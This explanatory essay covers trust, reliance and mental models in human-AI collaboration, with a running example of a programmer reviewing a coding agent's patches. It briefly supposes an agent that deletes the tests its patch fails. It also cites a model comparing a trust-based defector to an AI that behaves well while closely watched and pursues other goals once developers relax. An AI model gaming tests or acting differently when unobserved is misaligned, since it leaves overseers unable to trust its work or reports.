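# Trust in human-AI collaboration and the need to model another agent's mind

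## What trust, reliance and a model of another mind are

Research on trust in human-AI collaboration is about how far people depend on AI systems whose work they cannot, or do not, fully check. Management scholars and psychologists had long studied trust between people, and from the 1970s engineers applied the idea to autopilots, ship navigation and factory controllers, where an operator also has to decide when to let the machine continue and when to step in. Researchers now use the same terms for AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a person's behalf.

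For example, a programmer maintains an online shop's billing service, which sometimes charges a customer twice. She asks an AI coding agent to fix the fault. Twenty minutes later, the agent returns a patch (a set of proposed changes to the source code) of about 200 lines, with a note that all the tests pass. She can merge the patch now, which makes it part of the running program, or read it line by line first, which will take most of the afternoon. If she merges it unread and it is bad, customers lose money and she is responsible. But if she reads every line of every patch, the agent saves her little time.

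### Trust and reliance

Most researchers start from a definition that comes from the study of organizations. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines trust as the "willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The first party, the trustor, expects the second, the trustee, to do a particular thing that matters to the trustor, and is willing to depend on this whether or not the trustor can monitor or control the trustee. Trust in this sense requires having something to lose. If the programmer tries the patch on a throwaway copy of the service, with invented customers, the trial requires no trust because she is not vulnerable.

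In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See brought this research together for engineers. They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Their "agent" can be a person or an automated system. Mayer and colleagues limit the trustee to a party that the trustor perceives as acting with volition. They point out that a farmer who plants crops takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather.

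Lee and See call trust an attitude, where others had called it a willingness, to keep it separate from intentions and behaviour. They borrow a chain from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Workload, self-confidence and other factors affect the later steps, so defining trust as an intention or a behaviour would mix their effects with those of trust. Defining it as an attitude is also more convenient for AI systems, because it allows for a difference between what the programmer thinks of the agent and what she does with its patch.

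Reliance is the observable act of using another agent's output or handing it a task. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice, also separates reliance from trust. Trust is a subjective perception, which researchers commonly measure by asking people, while reliance shows in whether people accept or reject the advice.

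Trust and reliance can each occur without the other. Suppose it is two in the morning, double charges are piling up, and the only colleague who understood the billing code has left the company. The programmer doubts the patch but merges it because she has nothing better, so she relies on it without trusting it. Raees and Papangelis note that a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly. Mayer and colleagues describe a similar case between people, in which an employee cooperates with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for harming him.

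Trust without reliance is more ordinary. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. A programmer who trusts the agent will still fix a one-letter typo herself, because describing it would take longer.

Trustworthiness, unlike trust, belongs to the trustee. It is the agent's actual disposition and ability to do what the programmer trusts it to do, and it doesn't change when she reads a good or bad report about the agent. *Artificial Trust as a Tool in Human-AI Teams* (Centeio Jorge, Tielman and Jonker, 2022) treats trust as perceived trustworthiness, and perceptions can be wrong.

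Confidence is harder to pin down, since ordinary English treats it as a synonym of trust. Mayer and colleagues follow the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom the difference lies in whether a person considers the alternatives. Somebody who leaves the house every morning without a weapon, and never thinks about it, is in a situation of confidence. Somebody who picks one course over another, knowing that other people may disappoint them, is in a situation of trust. By this test a team that set its system to merge the agent's patches automatically, and has since forgotten the setting, has confidence in the agent. The programmer who weighs an afternoon of reading against the risk and then merges is trusting it. (In machine learning "confidence" has yet another meaning, namely a system's own estimate of the chance that its answer is right.)

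Trust also requires more than a predictable trustee. Mayer and colleagues observe that a boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, and that this is why nobody risks bringing any. A coding agent that deletes every test its patch fails would also be predictable, but that would not be a reason to trust it.

### What trust rests on

Mayer and colleagues argue that the question "Do you trust them?" is incomplete unless it says what they are being trusted to do. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) adopt this idea in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They treat all trust in an AI system as trust that some contract will hold, where a contract is any behaviour the user counts on, and they hold that a discussion of trust has to make the contract explicit. The patch involves several contracts. The programmer may count on it to stop the double charges, leave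 the rest of the billing unchanged, open no security hole, and be readable for whoever maintains the code next year. She can trust the agent for the first of these and not for the others.

Two lists of reasons for trust have become standard. For trust in people, Mayer and colleagues name ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is skill within a specific domain, so a gifted analyst may still be the wrong person to call an important customer. Benevolence is the trustee's wish to do good to the trustor, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means that the trustee keeps to principles the trustor finds acceptable. The three can vary independently. For example, a mentor may be able and honest but have no particular attachment to the young employee who is wondering whether to confess a mistake.

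Lee and See base trust in machines on performance, process and purpose, which Lee had worked out earlier with Neville Moray. Performance covers what the automation does and has done, including how reliably. Process covers how it operates and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose covers why its designers built it and whether the present use is one they intended. Lee and See match the two lists item by item, and the same match applies to the patch.

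| Trust in a person | Trust in a machine | What the programmer could look at |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Performance | How many of the agent's earlier patches to this service held up |
| Integrity | Process | Whether the agent reproduced the fault before changing anything, ran the full set of tests and left the tests alone |
| Benevolence | Purpose | Whether the developer built the agent to change payment code unsupervised, or to draft changes for a person to review |

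The bottom row fits automation worst. Lee and See acknowledge that loyalty, benevolence and shared values are the most central elements of trust between people, and that these reflect the trustee's intentions, which automation lacks. They answer that a machine embodies its designers' intentions, and add that people may ascribe motives to a machine anyway, particularly if it has human features such as speech. They were writing in 2004 about autopilots and process controllers. Their description fits less well for an agent that plans its own steps, runs tests and revises its work.

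Trust between people is also symmetrical in a way that trust in machines was not, because each person knows the other is forming a view of them and behaves accordingly. Lee and See report an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants ran a simulated pasteurization plant and could delegate control of a pump. Some delegated to an automatic controller, and others to what they believed was a human operator but was in fact the same controller. Those who believed they had a human partner were more likely to delegate if they thought that others saw them as untrustworthy. Participants with the automatic controller showed no such difference.

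Knowledge of one row of the table can also inform judgments about another. The programmer may infer from a hundred good patches that the agent works in a sound way, and she may use what she knows of how it works to estimate how it will do on a new kind of fault. Lee and See draw on studies of human relationships to argue that trust based on several rows can be quite stable, while trust based on only one is volatile. A programmer who knows only the agent's record has little other reason to trust it after the first bad patch.

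### Calibrated trust, over-reliance and under-reliance

Trust is calibrated when it matches the trustee's actual chance of doing what the trustor expects, so more trust is not always better. Lee and See draw this as a diagonal line on a chart of trust against capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues use "distrust" more strictly, for an actual belief that the other may act against one's interests, so a programmer who has never heard of the agent neither trusts nor distrusts it. Other terms for much the same ideal as calibrated trust include "appropriate", "warranted" and "justified" trust, which Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) list as keywords of a systematic review. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues use "warranted" more narrowly, for trust that really does let the user anticipate the system's behaviour, as opposed to trust that only feels as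 though it does.

Calibration describes the attitude of trust. The corresponding errors in behaviour are over-reliance, which is accepting the AI's output when one should reject it, and under-reliance, which is rejecting it when one should accept it. Both errors are older than AI agents, and engineers called them misuse and disuse. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, by contrast, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit they could have provided.

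Calibrated trust can still lead to bad decisions, as an invented example shows. Suppose the agent has written 100 patches for the shop, 50 for its web pages and 50 for billing. Of these, 48 web patches and 32 billing patches are good, which makes 80 in all. A programmer who gives every patch an 80% chance of being good is right on average but wrong about each half, since the true figures are 96% for web and 64% for billing. If she merges everything, she over-relies 20 times, 18 of them in billing. If she rejects every billing patch unread, she avoids those 18 bad patches but loses 32 good ones, which is under-reliance. Lee and See call what she lacks functional specificity, meaning trust that distinguishes between the different functions of a system. With it, she would know to read the billing patches first, though whether reading them is worthwhile depends on how long it takes and how much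 harm a bad patch would do.

Jacovi, Miller and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from an extreme case. They imagine a classifier that is no more accurate than a coin flip. Suppose users learn from an explanation that its errors follow a pattern, for example that a credit-scoring system does well on some groups of applicants and badly on others. They can then trust the system on particular cases, even though its overall accuracy has not changed. The researchers argue that what people call trust in a model's correctness depends on knowing the patterns that distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones.

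### Mental models and theory of mind

A person who has such patterns in mind has part of a mental model, an internal picture of how a system works and what it can do that the person uses to predict its behaviour. The idea appeared early in research on automation. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) credit Bonnie Muir's 1987 work with the view that trust begins with an accurate mental model, one that lets the operator understand and predict the system's behaviour.

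*Bridging the Gap*, a position paper from IBM by Ashktorab, Bouneffouf and colleagues, lists what these pictures contain, based on a study of people playing a word game with an AI partner. Players formed ideas about the partner's global behaviour, such as its overall strategy and whether it remembered earlier sessions. They also formed ideas about its local behaviour, meaning why it had just given one clue and not another. And they guessed at what it knew, for instance whether its training had covered geography or pop culture. The programmer could form the same three kinds of idea about the coding agent, for example that it tends to make small changes, that it edited this file because an error message named it, and that it has probably seen very little code for this payment provider.

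Theory of mind is the capacity to ascribe beliefs, goals and intentions to another agent and use them to predict what the agent will do. The primatologists David Premack and Guy Woodruff introduced the term in a 1978 paper on whether chimpanzees have this capacity. Psychologists usually test for it with false-belief tasks. In one such task, Sam leaves a rubber duck in a basket and goes out, and somebody moves the duck to a drawer. The person being tested then says where Sam will look when he comes back. To answer "the basket", they have to distinguish what Sam believes from what is true.

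The programmer could think about the AI that wrote the patch in two ways. She could draw on a mental model and think, "It does badly on code where two processes run at once," just as she might think that a spell checker does badly on surnames. Or she could ascribe a belief and a goal to it: "It thinks that customers can click the button only once, because nothing in the files it read suggested otherwise, and it is trying to get the tests to pass." Either thought could lead her to the same suspicious line of code. Researchers disagree about whether trust needs the second kind of thought.

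Researchers in human-computer interaction and machine learning use these terms differently from the way described above. In human-computer interaction, as Ashktorab and colleagues describe it, "mental model" is the usual term for a user's picture of an AI system, including its intentions, knowledge and skills. It therefore covers much of what a psychologist would call theory of mind. In machine learning, "theory of mind" commonly means an AI system's ability to model others, including humans. Researchers look for it by giving language models false-belief tasks or by training systems to predict what others will do. The standard of proof also differs, as some of these researchers count successful prediction as enough even when the system represents no beliefs.

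Ashktorab and colleagues also distinguish between first-order and second-order models, either of which can be held by the person or the agent. A first-order model is one party's picture of the other, such as what the programmer thinks the agent knows. A second-order model is one party's picture of how the other sees it. For example, the programmer may think the agent assumes she already knows about the timeout setting it left unchanged.

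### The three claims

Three claims connect trust, reliance and models of another mind, and any one of them could be false even if the others were true. The first is that trust largely determines whether collaboration between a human and an AI system works. The second is that trusting another agent requires a model of its mind. The third is that a gap between what the human and the AI know, either about each other or about the case at hand, distorts reliance.

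## Why collaboration depends on trust, and how far

The claim that trust largely determines whether collaboration works rests on an argument about the cost of checking:

1. Partners who divide a task depend on each other's work.
2. Checking everything a partner does costs about as much as doing it.
3. So dividing the task saves effort only if the partners act on some work that they have not checked.
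4. Trust governs when people do this.
5. So the gains from collaboration depend on trust.

Dependence is part of what researchers mean by collaboration. In *Collaborative human-AI trust (CHAI-T)*, McGrath, Duenser and colleagues (2024) call a person and a machine a team only if they share an objective, need each other to reach it, and respond to each other over time. They expect trust to limit the need for time-consuming control and monitoring in these teams, as it does in human teams.

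The premise about checking is too strong, because some work is easy to check. Anyone can judge a spelling correction at a glance, and a patch that would take two days to write may take an afternoon to read. The premise about trust is also incomplete, because people act on unchecked work when a mistake would do them little harm. Putting numbers on the decision shows how much still depends on trust.

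### When relying pays

Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust*, give a rule for accepting an AI system's decision, as part of a framework that computes trust from a person's beliefs about the system. Let p be the chance, as the person sees it, that the system's output is good. Accepting the output then has an expected value of

p·U(success) + (1 − p)·U(failure),

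where U(success) is what a good output is worth to the person and U(failure), a negative number, is what a bad one costs. Declining has a value of −C, where C is the cost of turning the output down. The person accepts if accepting has the higher value, which is the case when

p > (−U(failure) − C) / (U(success) − U(failure)).

Suppose a good patch is worth 10 to the programmer and a bad one is worth −40. She cannot leave the fault in place, so if she declines the patch she has to write her own fix. That fix is also worth 10 but takes time she values at 15, for a net value of −5. If p is the probability that the patch is good, merging it is worth 10p − 40(1 − p), or 50p − 40, which exceeds −5 when p is above 0.7. In the earlier example, 96% of the agent's web patches and 64% of its billing patches were good. So she should merge the web patches and decline the billing ones, provided she knows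 these figures.

The threshold moves with the circumstances, even if the agent and her opinion of it stay the same.

| Situation | Good patch | Bad patch | Declining | She merges if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | +10 | −40 | −5 | 0.70 |
| A colleague has almost finished a fix of his own | +10 | −40 | −1 | 0.78 |
| Nobody else can fix it and customers are waiting | +10 | −40 | −20 | 0.40 |
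| A bad patch would also corrupt the accounts | +10 | −90 | −5 | 0.85 |
| One command restores the old version | +10 | −10 | −5 | 0.25 |

With customers waiting, it makes sense for her to merge a patch that she thinks is as likely to be bad as good. This is reliance without trust, as described in the previous section, so nobody can infer high trust from the merge alone. The last row shows that a team can also get by with less trust if it makes mistakes easier to undo.

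She could also read the patch before deciding. Suppose reading lowers her payoff by k and always reveals whether the patch is good. She then merges it if it is good and writes her own fix if it is not, so reading is worth 10p − 5(1 − p) − k. This is better than merging unread when p is below 1 − k/35. If k is 7, she should merge unread only when p is above 0.8, and if k is 3.5, only when p is above 0.9. The easier the patch is to check, the more she needs to trust the agent before it makes sense to skip the check. If k were zero, she would always read the patch and would not need to trust the agent at all.

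Reading must also take less time on average than writing her own fix straight away, which it does when p is above k/15. When k reaches 10.5, which is 70% of the 15 her own fix would take, both limits equal 0.7 and reading is never worthwhile, whatever she thinks of the agent. The argument therefore needs only a weaker premise about checking, because a full check can stop being worthwhile well before it takes as long as the work itself. Real reviewers also miss faults, which makes reading less useful than it is in this example.

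### Trust as reduced monitoring

The rule covers a single decision, but the programmer will receive many patches from the same agent. She can learn from the early ones and then choose how often to keep checking. *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (Han, Perret and Powers, 2020) models trust as choosing to check less often.

The researchers' model is a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which two players either cooperate or defect each round, for 50 rounds on average. If both cooperate, each gets 1, and if both defect, each gets 0. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Their example is an online sales agent that cooperates by recommending products that suit the customer and defects by pushing expensive extras, while the customer cooperates by continuing to use it. The model's new feature is that it deducts 0.25 per round from a player who finds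 out what the partner did. Most such models provide this information without a deduction.

The players follow one of five strategies:

- Always cooperate.
- Always defect.
- Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move and therefore pays for a check in every round.
- Trust-based cooperation, which starts as tit-for-tat. Once the partner has cooperated three more times than it has defected, the player cooperates without checking in most rounds and checks with a probability of one in four. If a check reveals a defection, the player goes back to tit-for-tat for good.
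- Trust-based defection, which cooperates until the other player should have started to trust it, and then always defects.

Trust raises the payoffs of two cooperators but exposes a cooperator to losses against a defector. Two tit-for-tat players earn 0.75 each per round because they check every round, which reduces their payoffs. Two trust-based cooperators each earn 0.75 per round for the first three rounds and about 0.94 after that. Over 50 rounds, each earns roughly 46, compared with 37.5 for a tit-for-tat player. A trust-based cooperator who meets a trust-based defector loses 1 per round until a check exposes the defector, which takes four rounds on average. The defector earns about 10 over 50 rounds, far less than it would have earned as one of two trust-based cooperators.

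But if the trusting player checks only one round in 25, the defector exploits them for about 21 rounds and earns about 45, not far below the 49 that two equally trusting cooperators would each earn.

Han and colleagues then let a population of 100 players copy whichever strategies did well, and recorded how much of the time each strategy prevailed. Trust-based cooperation was the most common strategy when each check reduced a player's payoff by between 0 and 0.3. When checks reduced it by much more, most of the population always defected. Longer relationships favoured trust because they left more time to recover from early exploitation. In short relationships with very high stakes, trust-based defectors took over because even one successful betrayal brought a large gain. An intermediate level of trust worked best, because players who checked too often reduced their own payoffs and players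 who checked too rarely let defectors exploit them. Adding the trust-based strategies usually raised overall cooperation, but lowered it when checks had little effect on payoffs and trusting players seldom made them.

In *Disentangling trust from cooperation*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) extend the model to games with less temptation to defect, and to players who sometimes defect by mistake. Trust-based cooperation remained common in all these games. But in stag-hunt games, where a player does best by cooperating with a cooperator, trust barely raised cooperation, because players who never check also did well. When players made mistakes, trust raised cooperation in the stag-hunt games too. One slip between two tit-for-tat players sets off a series of retaliations, whereas a trusting player often misses the slip because she did not check that round.

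Mistakes matter more for the programmer than for the sales agent's customer, since a bad patch usually comes from an error, not an attempt to exploit her. Still, the researchers compare the trust-based defector to an AI system that behaves well while its developers watch it closely and pursues other goals once they relax. The simplifications they list include a fixed number of rounds before trust sets in, a fixed rate of checking afterwards, and players who never regain trust in a partner once they lose it.

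The models support the premise that acting on unchecked work can be beneficial, and they specify when. They cannot show that an attitude of trust makes people do this, because they define trust as reduced checking. This definition lets researchers observe trust in both people and machines. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment with human players in which an investor could pay to learn what the partner had done with the money. When this information had a price, people bought less of it, and they bought less in later rounds than in earlier ones.

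### Results of joint work

If collaboration works, the person and the AI together should do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, tested this across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. For each experiment, they compared the combination with whichever partner did better alone. They express the difference as Hedges' g, which measures it in standard deviations so that results on different scales can be compared. A negative g means the combination did worse than the better partner.

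| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the better partner, all tasks | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Tasks that involve choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Tasks that involve creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Cases where the human alone beat the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Cases where the AI alone beat the human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
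| Combination against the human alone, all tasks | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |

On average, AI helped people, but the combination did not achieve complementarity. The gain on creative tasks is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, although the difference between creative and decision tasks is statistically significant.

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that much of the loss comes from people misjudging when to follow the AI. They point to experiments that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. They hypothesize that people who are good at a task can also tell which of the AI's answers to accept, while people who are bad at it overrule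 the AI when it is right.

The results do not directly test the argument about the time and effort that checking takes. In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's input and made the final decision, and only three of the experiments assigned separate parts of the task to the person and the AI in advance. The researchers also compared performance on measures such as accuracy, error and quality, which do not capture the time a programmer saves by merging good patches unread. The meta-analysis does show that letting people decide case by case whether to follow an AI often wastes part of what the AI could contribute.

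This may be partly because participants had little chance to learn how good the AI was. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials and never told participants the right answers. Only ten of the papers included conditions that did. When participants saw both explanations of the AI's answers and the correct outcomes, the human-AI combination tended to outperform the better of the two working alone (g = 0.30). When they saw explanations without outcomes, it did worse (g = −0.31). The positive figure is uncertain, and none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies may explain the gap.

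*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) did find complementarity, in trivia tournaments where 23 experienced players formed teams with 16 AI agents. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then settled on a final answer. The teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and those of a randomly chosen AI teammate 59.4%. Their final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with the 77.6% they would have scored by always picking the better of the two AI answers in hindsight. Teams over-relied on the AI in 1.7% of cases and under-relied on it in 3.9%. However, the question writers had looked for questions on which people and AI systems have different weaknesses, so collaboration may help less on other tasks.

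### Whether trust predicts reliance

The argument also assumes that people who trust an AI more will rely on it more. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested part of this assumption with 240 participants, who worked on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures. The AI outputs were scripted, and the researchers set their accuracy for each task. Participants estimated the AI's accuracy, and in each trial either accepted its output or acted on their own.

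People's estimates of the AI's accuracy were a better predictor of whether they accepted its output than their confidence in their own ability. Those who generally tended to trust automation also started with higher estimates. People adjusted their estimates only about half as much as the evidence warranted, so a first impression could affect their choices for some time. An estimate of accuracy is only part of trust as Lee and See define it, but it is the part that enters the threshold rule as p.

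In the trivia tournaments, the effect of trust depended on whether the players could see the AI's answer first. For some questions, the first player to press a buzzer could answer, and a wrong answer given too early cost the team points. The AI teammates could buzz too, unless their team had muted them for the rest of the game. Teams had to decide whether to mute an AI without seeing what it would answer, and its recent accuracy was the strongest predictor of their choice.

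When teams could read the answers, an AI's reputation hardly came up. One of the researchers, an experienced player, reviewed recordings of the discussions and noted the reasons behind each revised answer. Agreement between the two AI teammates accounted for 54.8%, the players' own knowledge for 35.0%, and the reputation of a particular AI for 2.0%. So a general view of the AI mattered most when the players had no answer to judge. The programmer is in the same position when she merges a patch without reading it.

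Acting on distrust helped eight of the nine teams, which scored more points by muting their AI teammates than they would have by leaving them active. But their timing was poor. In 73% of cases they muted an AI too late, often after it had lost them points. In another 18% they muted it too early, by almost ten questions on average.

Trusting or liking a partner is also different from doing well with it. The best-known example comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and help each other with a limited number of hints. By 2021, AI agents that had learned the game by playing with copies of themselves scored slightly higher with human partners than agents that followed hand-written rules. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports a best average of 15.8 points for a learned agent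 and 15 for a rule-based one, each playing with a different group of people, and 17 for pairs of humans. Yet people regarded the rule-based agents as better teammates, and a study by Siu and colleagues found the same that year.

Some newer agents have closed this gap. For *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025), 241 people each played four games with one AI partner and four with another, without knowing which kind they had. They then rated the partners and answered questions such as which one they trusted more. Some of the learned agents were among the highest in both teamwork ratings and scores. An agent can therefore perform well and be liked, although the older result shows that improving one need not improve the other. In both studies, people had to play with their assigned partner. A player who could choose might have dropped the higher-scoring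 partner and lost whatever advantage it offered.

### How users supervise coding agents

Outside the laboratory, the best evidence on monitoring comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Users can require it to ask permission before each action, or let it approve its own actions and interrupt it when they want to. In a study that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users let the agent approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and this share rose with experience, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

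Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, reports that people with around ten sessions interrupt in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how users supervise the agent. Beginners approve each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something needs their attention.

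This resembles trust-based cooperation in the evolutionary model, which also begins with constant checks and moves to occasional ones. But the model's players check at random, while users can respond to what they see. Factors other than trust could also explain the data. People who dislike the agent may stop using it, leaving mostly those who got on well with it in the experienced group. The Decoder adds that the agent itself kept improving and that experienced users set it more ambitious tasks. Users also interrupt to give the agent more information, so an interruption is not always a sign of distrust.

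Later figures suggest that many approvals involve little checking. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. The threshold rule predicts some difference, because most individual commands are harmless, while a bad plan can waste hours of work.

Habit seems to play a part as well. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

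These figures come from a vendor, Anthropic, which published them to argue for replacing most permission requests with an automated check. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a dangerous command could not harm their own projects, so they had less reason to look closely than they would have at work. Even so, the drop over the course of a session is hard to attribute to growing, well-founded trust in the agent. It looks more like fatigue, which means that a high approval rate can reflect reliance with little trust behind it.

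### Trust or calibrated reliance

Some researchers object that trust is the wrong thing to study. The result of joint work depends on which outputs people accept and which they reject, whatever they feel about the system. Raees and Papangelis argue that researchers cannot tell from measurements of trust whether people rely on AI appropriately, that is, whether they tell good advice from bad and act on the difference. Someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them. On this view, a programmer who merged all the good patches and no bad ones would gain nothing by trusting the agent more. Researchers should therefore measure her decisions instead of asking about her attitude.

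The objection is right about the quality of the final decisions, and the trivia players' reasons for revising their answers support it. But the programmer usually has to inspect patches to tell good ones from bad, and the argument started from the effort that inspection takes. Before any patch exists, she has to decide whether to use the agent, which jobs to give it and how closely to watch it. She can base these decisions only on her general view of the agent and of the stakes. McGrath and colleagues similarly argue that when people have little hope of understanding how a system reached its result, their level of trust often guides their choice to use it.

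Attitudes therefore still affect adoption and monitoring, as the experiment by Biswas and colleagues and the muting decisions suggest. But more trust does not necessarily lead to better results. In the evolutionary model, players who trusted too readily made defection profitable, and most of the trivia teams left their weak AI teammates active for too long.

Calibrated reliance may depend on some earlier trust. A programmer who expects the agent to ruin the billing code will never give it a billing fault to fix, so she will never see results that could change her mind. If she trusts it enough to try it on a few faults whose fixes are easy to undo, she can use the results to estimate p.

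## Whether trusting an agent requires a model of its mind

The programmer could use a few trial fixes to estimate how often the agent's patches are good. The researchers Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone argue that trusting an agent also means holding beliefs about what it wants and intends, so the trustor needs a theory of its mind. They developed this view for software agents that delegate tasks to each other, and they apply it to people as well.

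### The argument

Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Principles of Trust for MAS*, start with reliance on objects and tools and work up to trust between social agents. They argue for the role of a theory of mind in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000). Laid out in steps, the argument is:

1. To trust someone is to expect them to do something that serves a goal of one's own.
2. Whether they do it depends on whether they can (competence) and whether they actually will (disposition).
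3. If the trustee has goals of its own, whether it will depends on what it intends and whether it keeps to that intention.
4. Judging this means ascribing beliefs, goals and intentions to it.
5. So trusting an agent with goals of its own requires a theory of its mind.

Suppose the programmer hires a human contractor to fix the double charges. Castelfranchi and Falcone list seven beliefs that make up her trust in him. Four of them could equally be about a tool: that he can fix the fault, that he will do it, that she is better off relying on him than not, and that the fault will be gone as a result. The other three are about his mind: that he has decided to do the job, that he will not drop it for a better-paid one, and that he believes he can do it. They include the last because it is hard to trust someone who does not trust himself.

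The conclusion applies only to trustees with goals. Castelfranchi and Falcone say that a trustee need not be a cognitive agent, though their 2000 paper considers only cognitive agents. In their 2020 handbook chapter, *Trust*, they still maintain that people can trust instruments and technologies. They also allow, in a footnote to the 2000 paper, that rational trust can come from repeated experience, without any model of the process behind the results. Their position therefore does not support the claim that trusting an agent requires a model of its mind.

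### Trust as a probability

Many economists and game theorists treat trust as the probability that the trustee will do what the trustor needs, as estimated by the trustor. This is the p in the previous section's threshold rule. The economist Oliver Williamson concluded that "trust" is then a redundant word for calculated risk, at least in commerce. Castelfranchi and Falcone agree that the word would be redundant if trust were only a probability. They accept that trust implies a probability, but argue that the trustor derives it from other beliefs, and that anyone who keeps only the number loses information they need.

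A theory that reduces trust to a probability cannot explain why people ask about some facts and not others when deciding whether to trust someone. Castelfranchi and Falcone imagine an anxious father whose daughter is going somewhere with a young man from her brother's school. The father asks his son about the young man's character, upbringing and morals, rather than for the probability that the young man will assault her. The colour of the young man's car would not matter to him.

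Nor does the number tell people how to improve their chances. Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate the degree of trust as a product:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × intention × persistence.

Each term measures how strongly the trustor believes that its condition holds. Opportunity covers outside circumstances, and the last two terms together give the strength of the belief that the trustee will do the act.

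Suppose two contractors both have an ability of 0.95. The first is almost sure to do the work (0.95), but he can work only at night, when the payment provider's test server is often down, so his opportunity is 0.6. The second can use the server nearly whenever he likes (0.95), but he has taken on too many jobs, and the programmer puts the chance that he will see this one through at 0.6. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.54 for both. If the programmer persuades the provider to keep the server running all the time, the product rises to 0.90 for the first contractor but only 0.57 for the second. A bonus for finishing would raise the second contractor's product more.

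Castelfranchi and Falcone add that people may accept one risk and refuse another of the same size, depending on whether they doubt the person or the circumstances. Under the threshold rule, people should treat the two risks alike if the payoffs are the same. But the cause of a failure often affects how much harm it does. A contractor who cannot reach the server will probably report it, while one who has lost interest may hand in careless work and keep quiet.

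A defender of the probability view can reply that all these terms are probabilities too, and that a careful trustor would estimate each one. The defender then gives up the single number that was being criticised. But little of the case against that number depends on minds, since opportunity and ability matter for a pump as much as for a contractor. Only intention and persistence involve a mind, and a trustor might be able to estimate even these from past behaviour. The formula also assumes that the terms are independent, which is doubtful for people. A contractor who finds the job harder than he expected may also be more likely to abandon it.

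### Goodwill, commitment and interest

Philosophers have mostly asked how trust differs from mere reliance. Annette Baier proposed in 1986 that trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, Nguyen illustrates her distinction with someone who happens to pass his door at five to noon every day, which he uses as a signal to go and teach. If the person doesn't pass one day, Nguyen has no grounds for complaint, but if they had promised to knock and didn't, he would feel betrayed.

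Baier concluded that a person who trusts another relies on that person's goodwill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* collects the main objections to this. People trust strangers without assuming any goodwill, and a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. Karen Jones at first added that the trusted person must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. She later dropped goodwill because the term meant either friendly feeling, which is too narrow, or any positive motive, which is too vague. On her later view, a trustworthy person treats being counted on as a reason to act.

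Russell Hardin argued that trustworthy people make the trustor's interests part of their own because they want the relationship to continue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates an objection with an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well, but only because he wants to keep them around for his sexual fantasies. He is reliable, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his reason.

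Katherine Hawley held that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. Her account leaves out motives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes her example of a colleague who always brings too much lunch, so that Hawley gets the leftovers. She relies on this but does not trust the colleague to feed her. But if the two regularly plan to eat together and the colleague describes tomorrow's menu, Hawley can reasonably expect an apology when the colleague brings no lunch.

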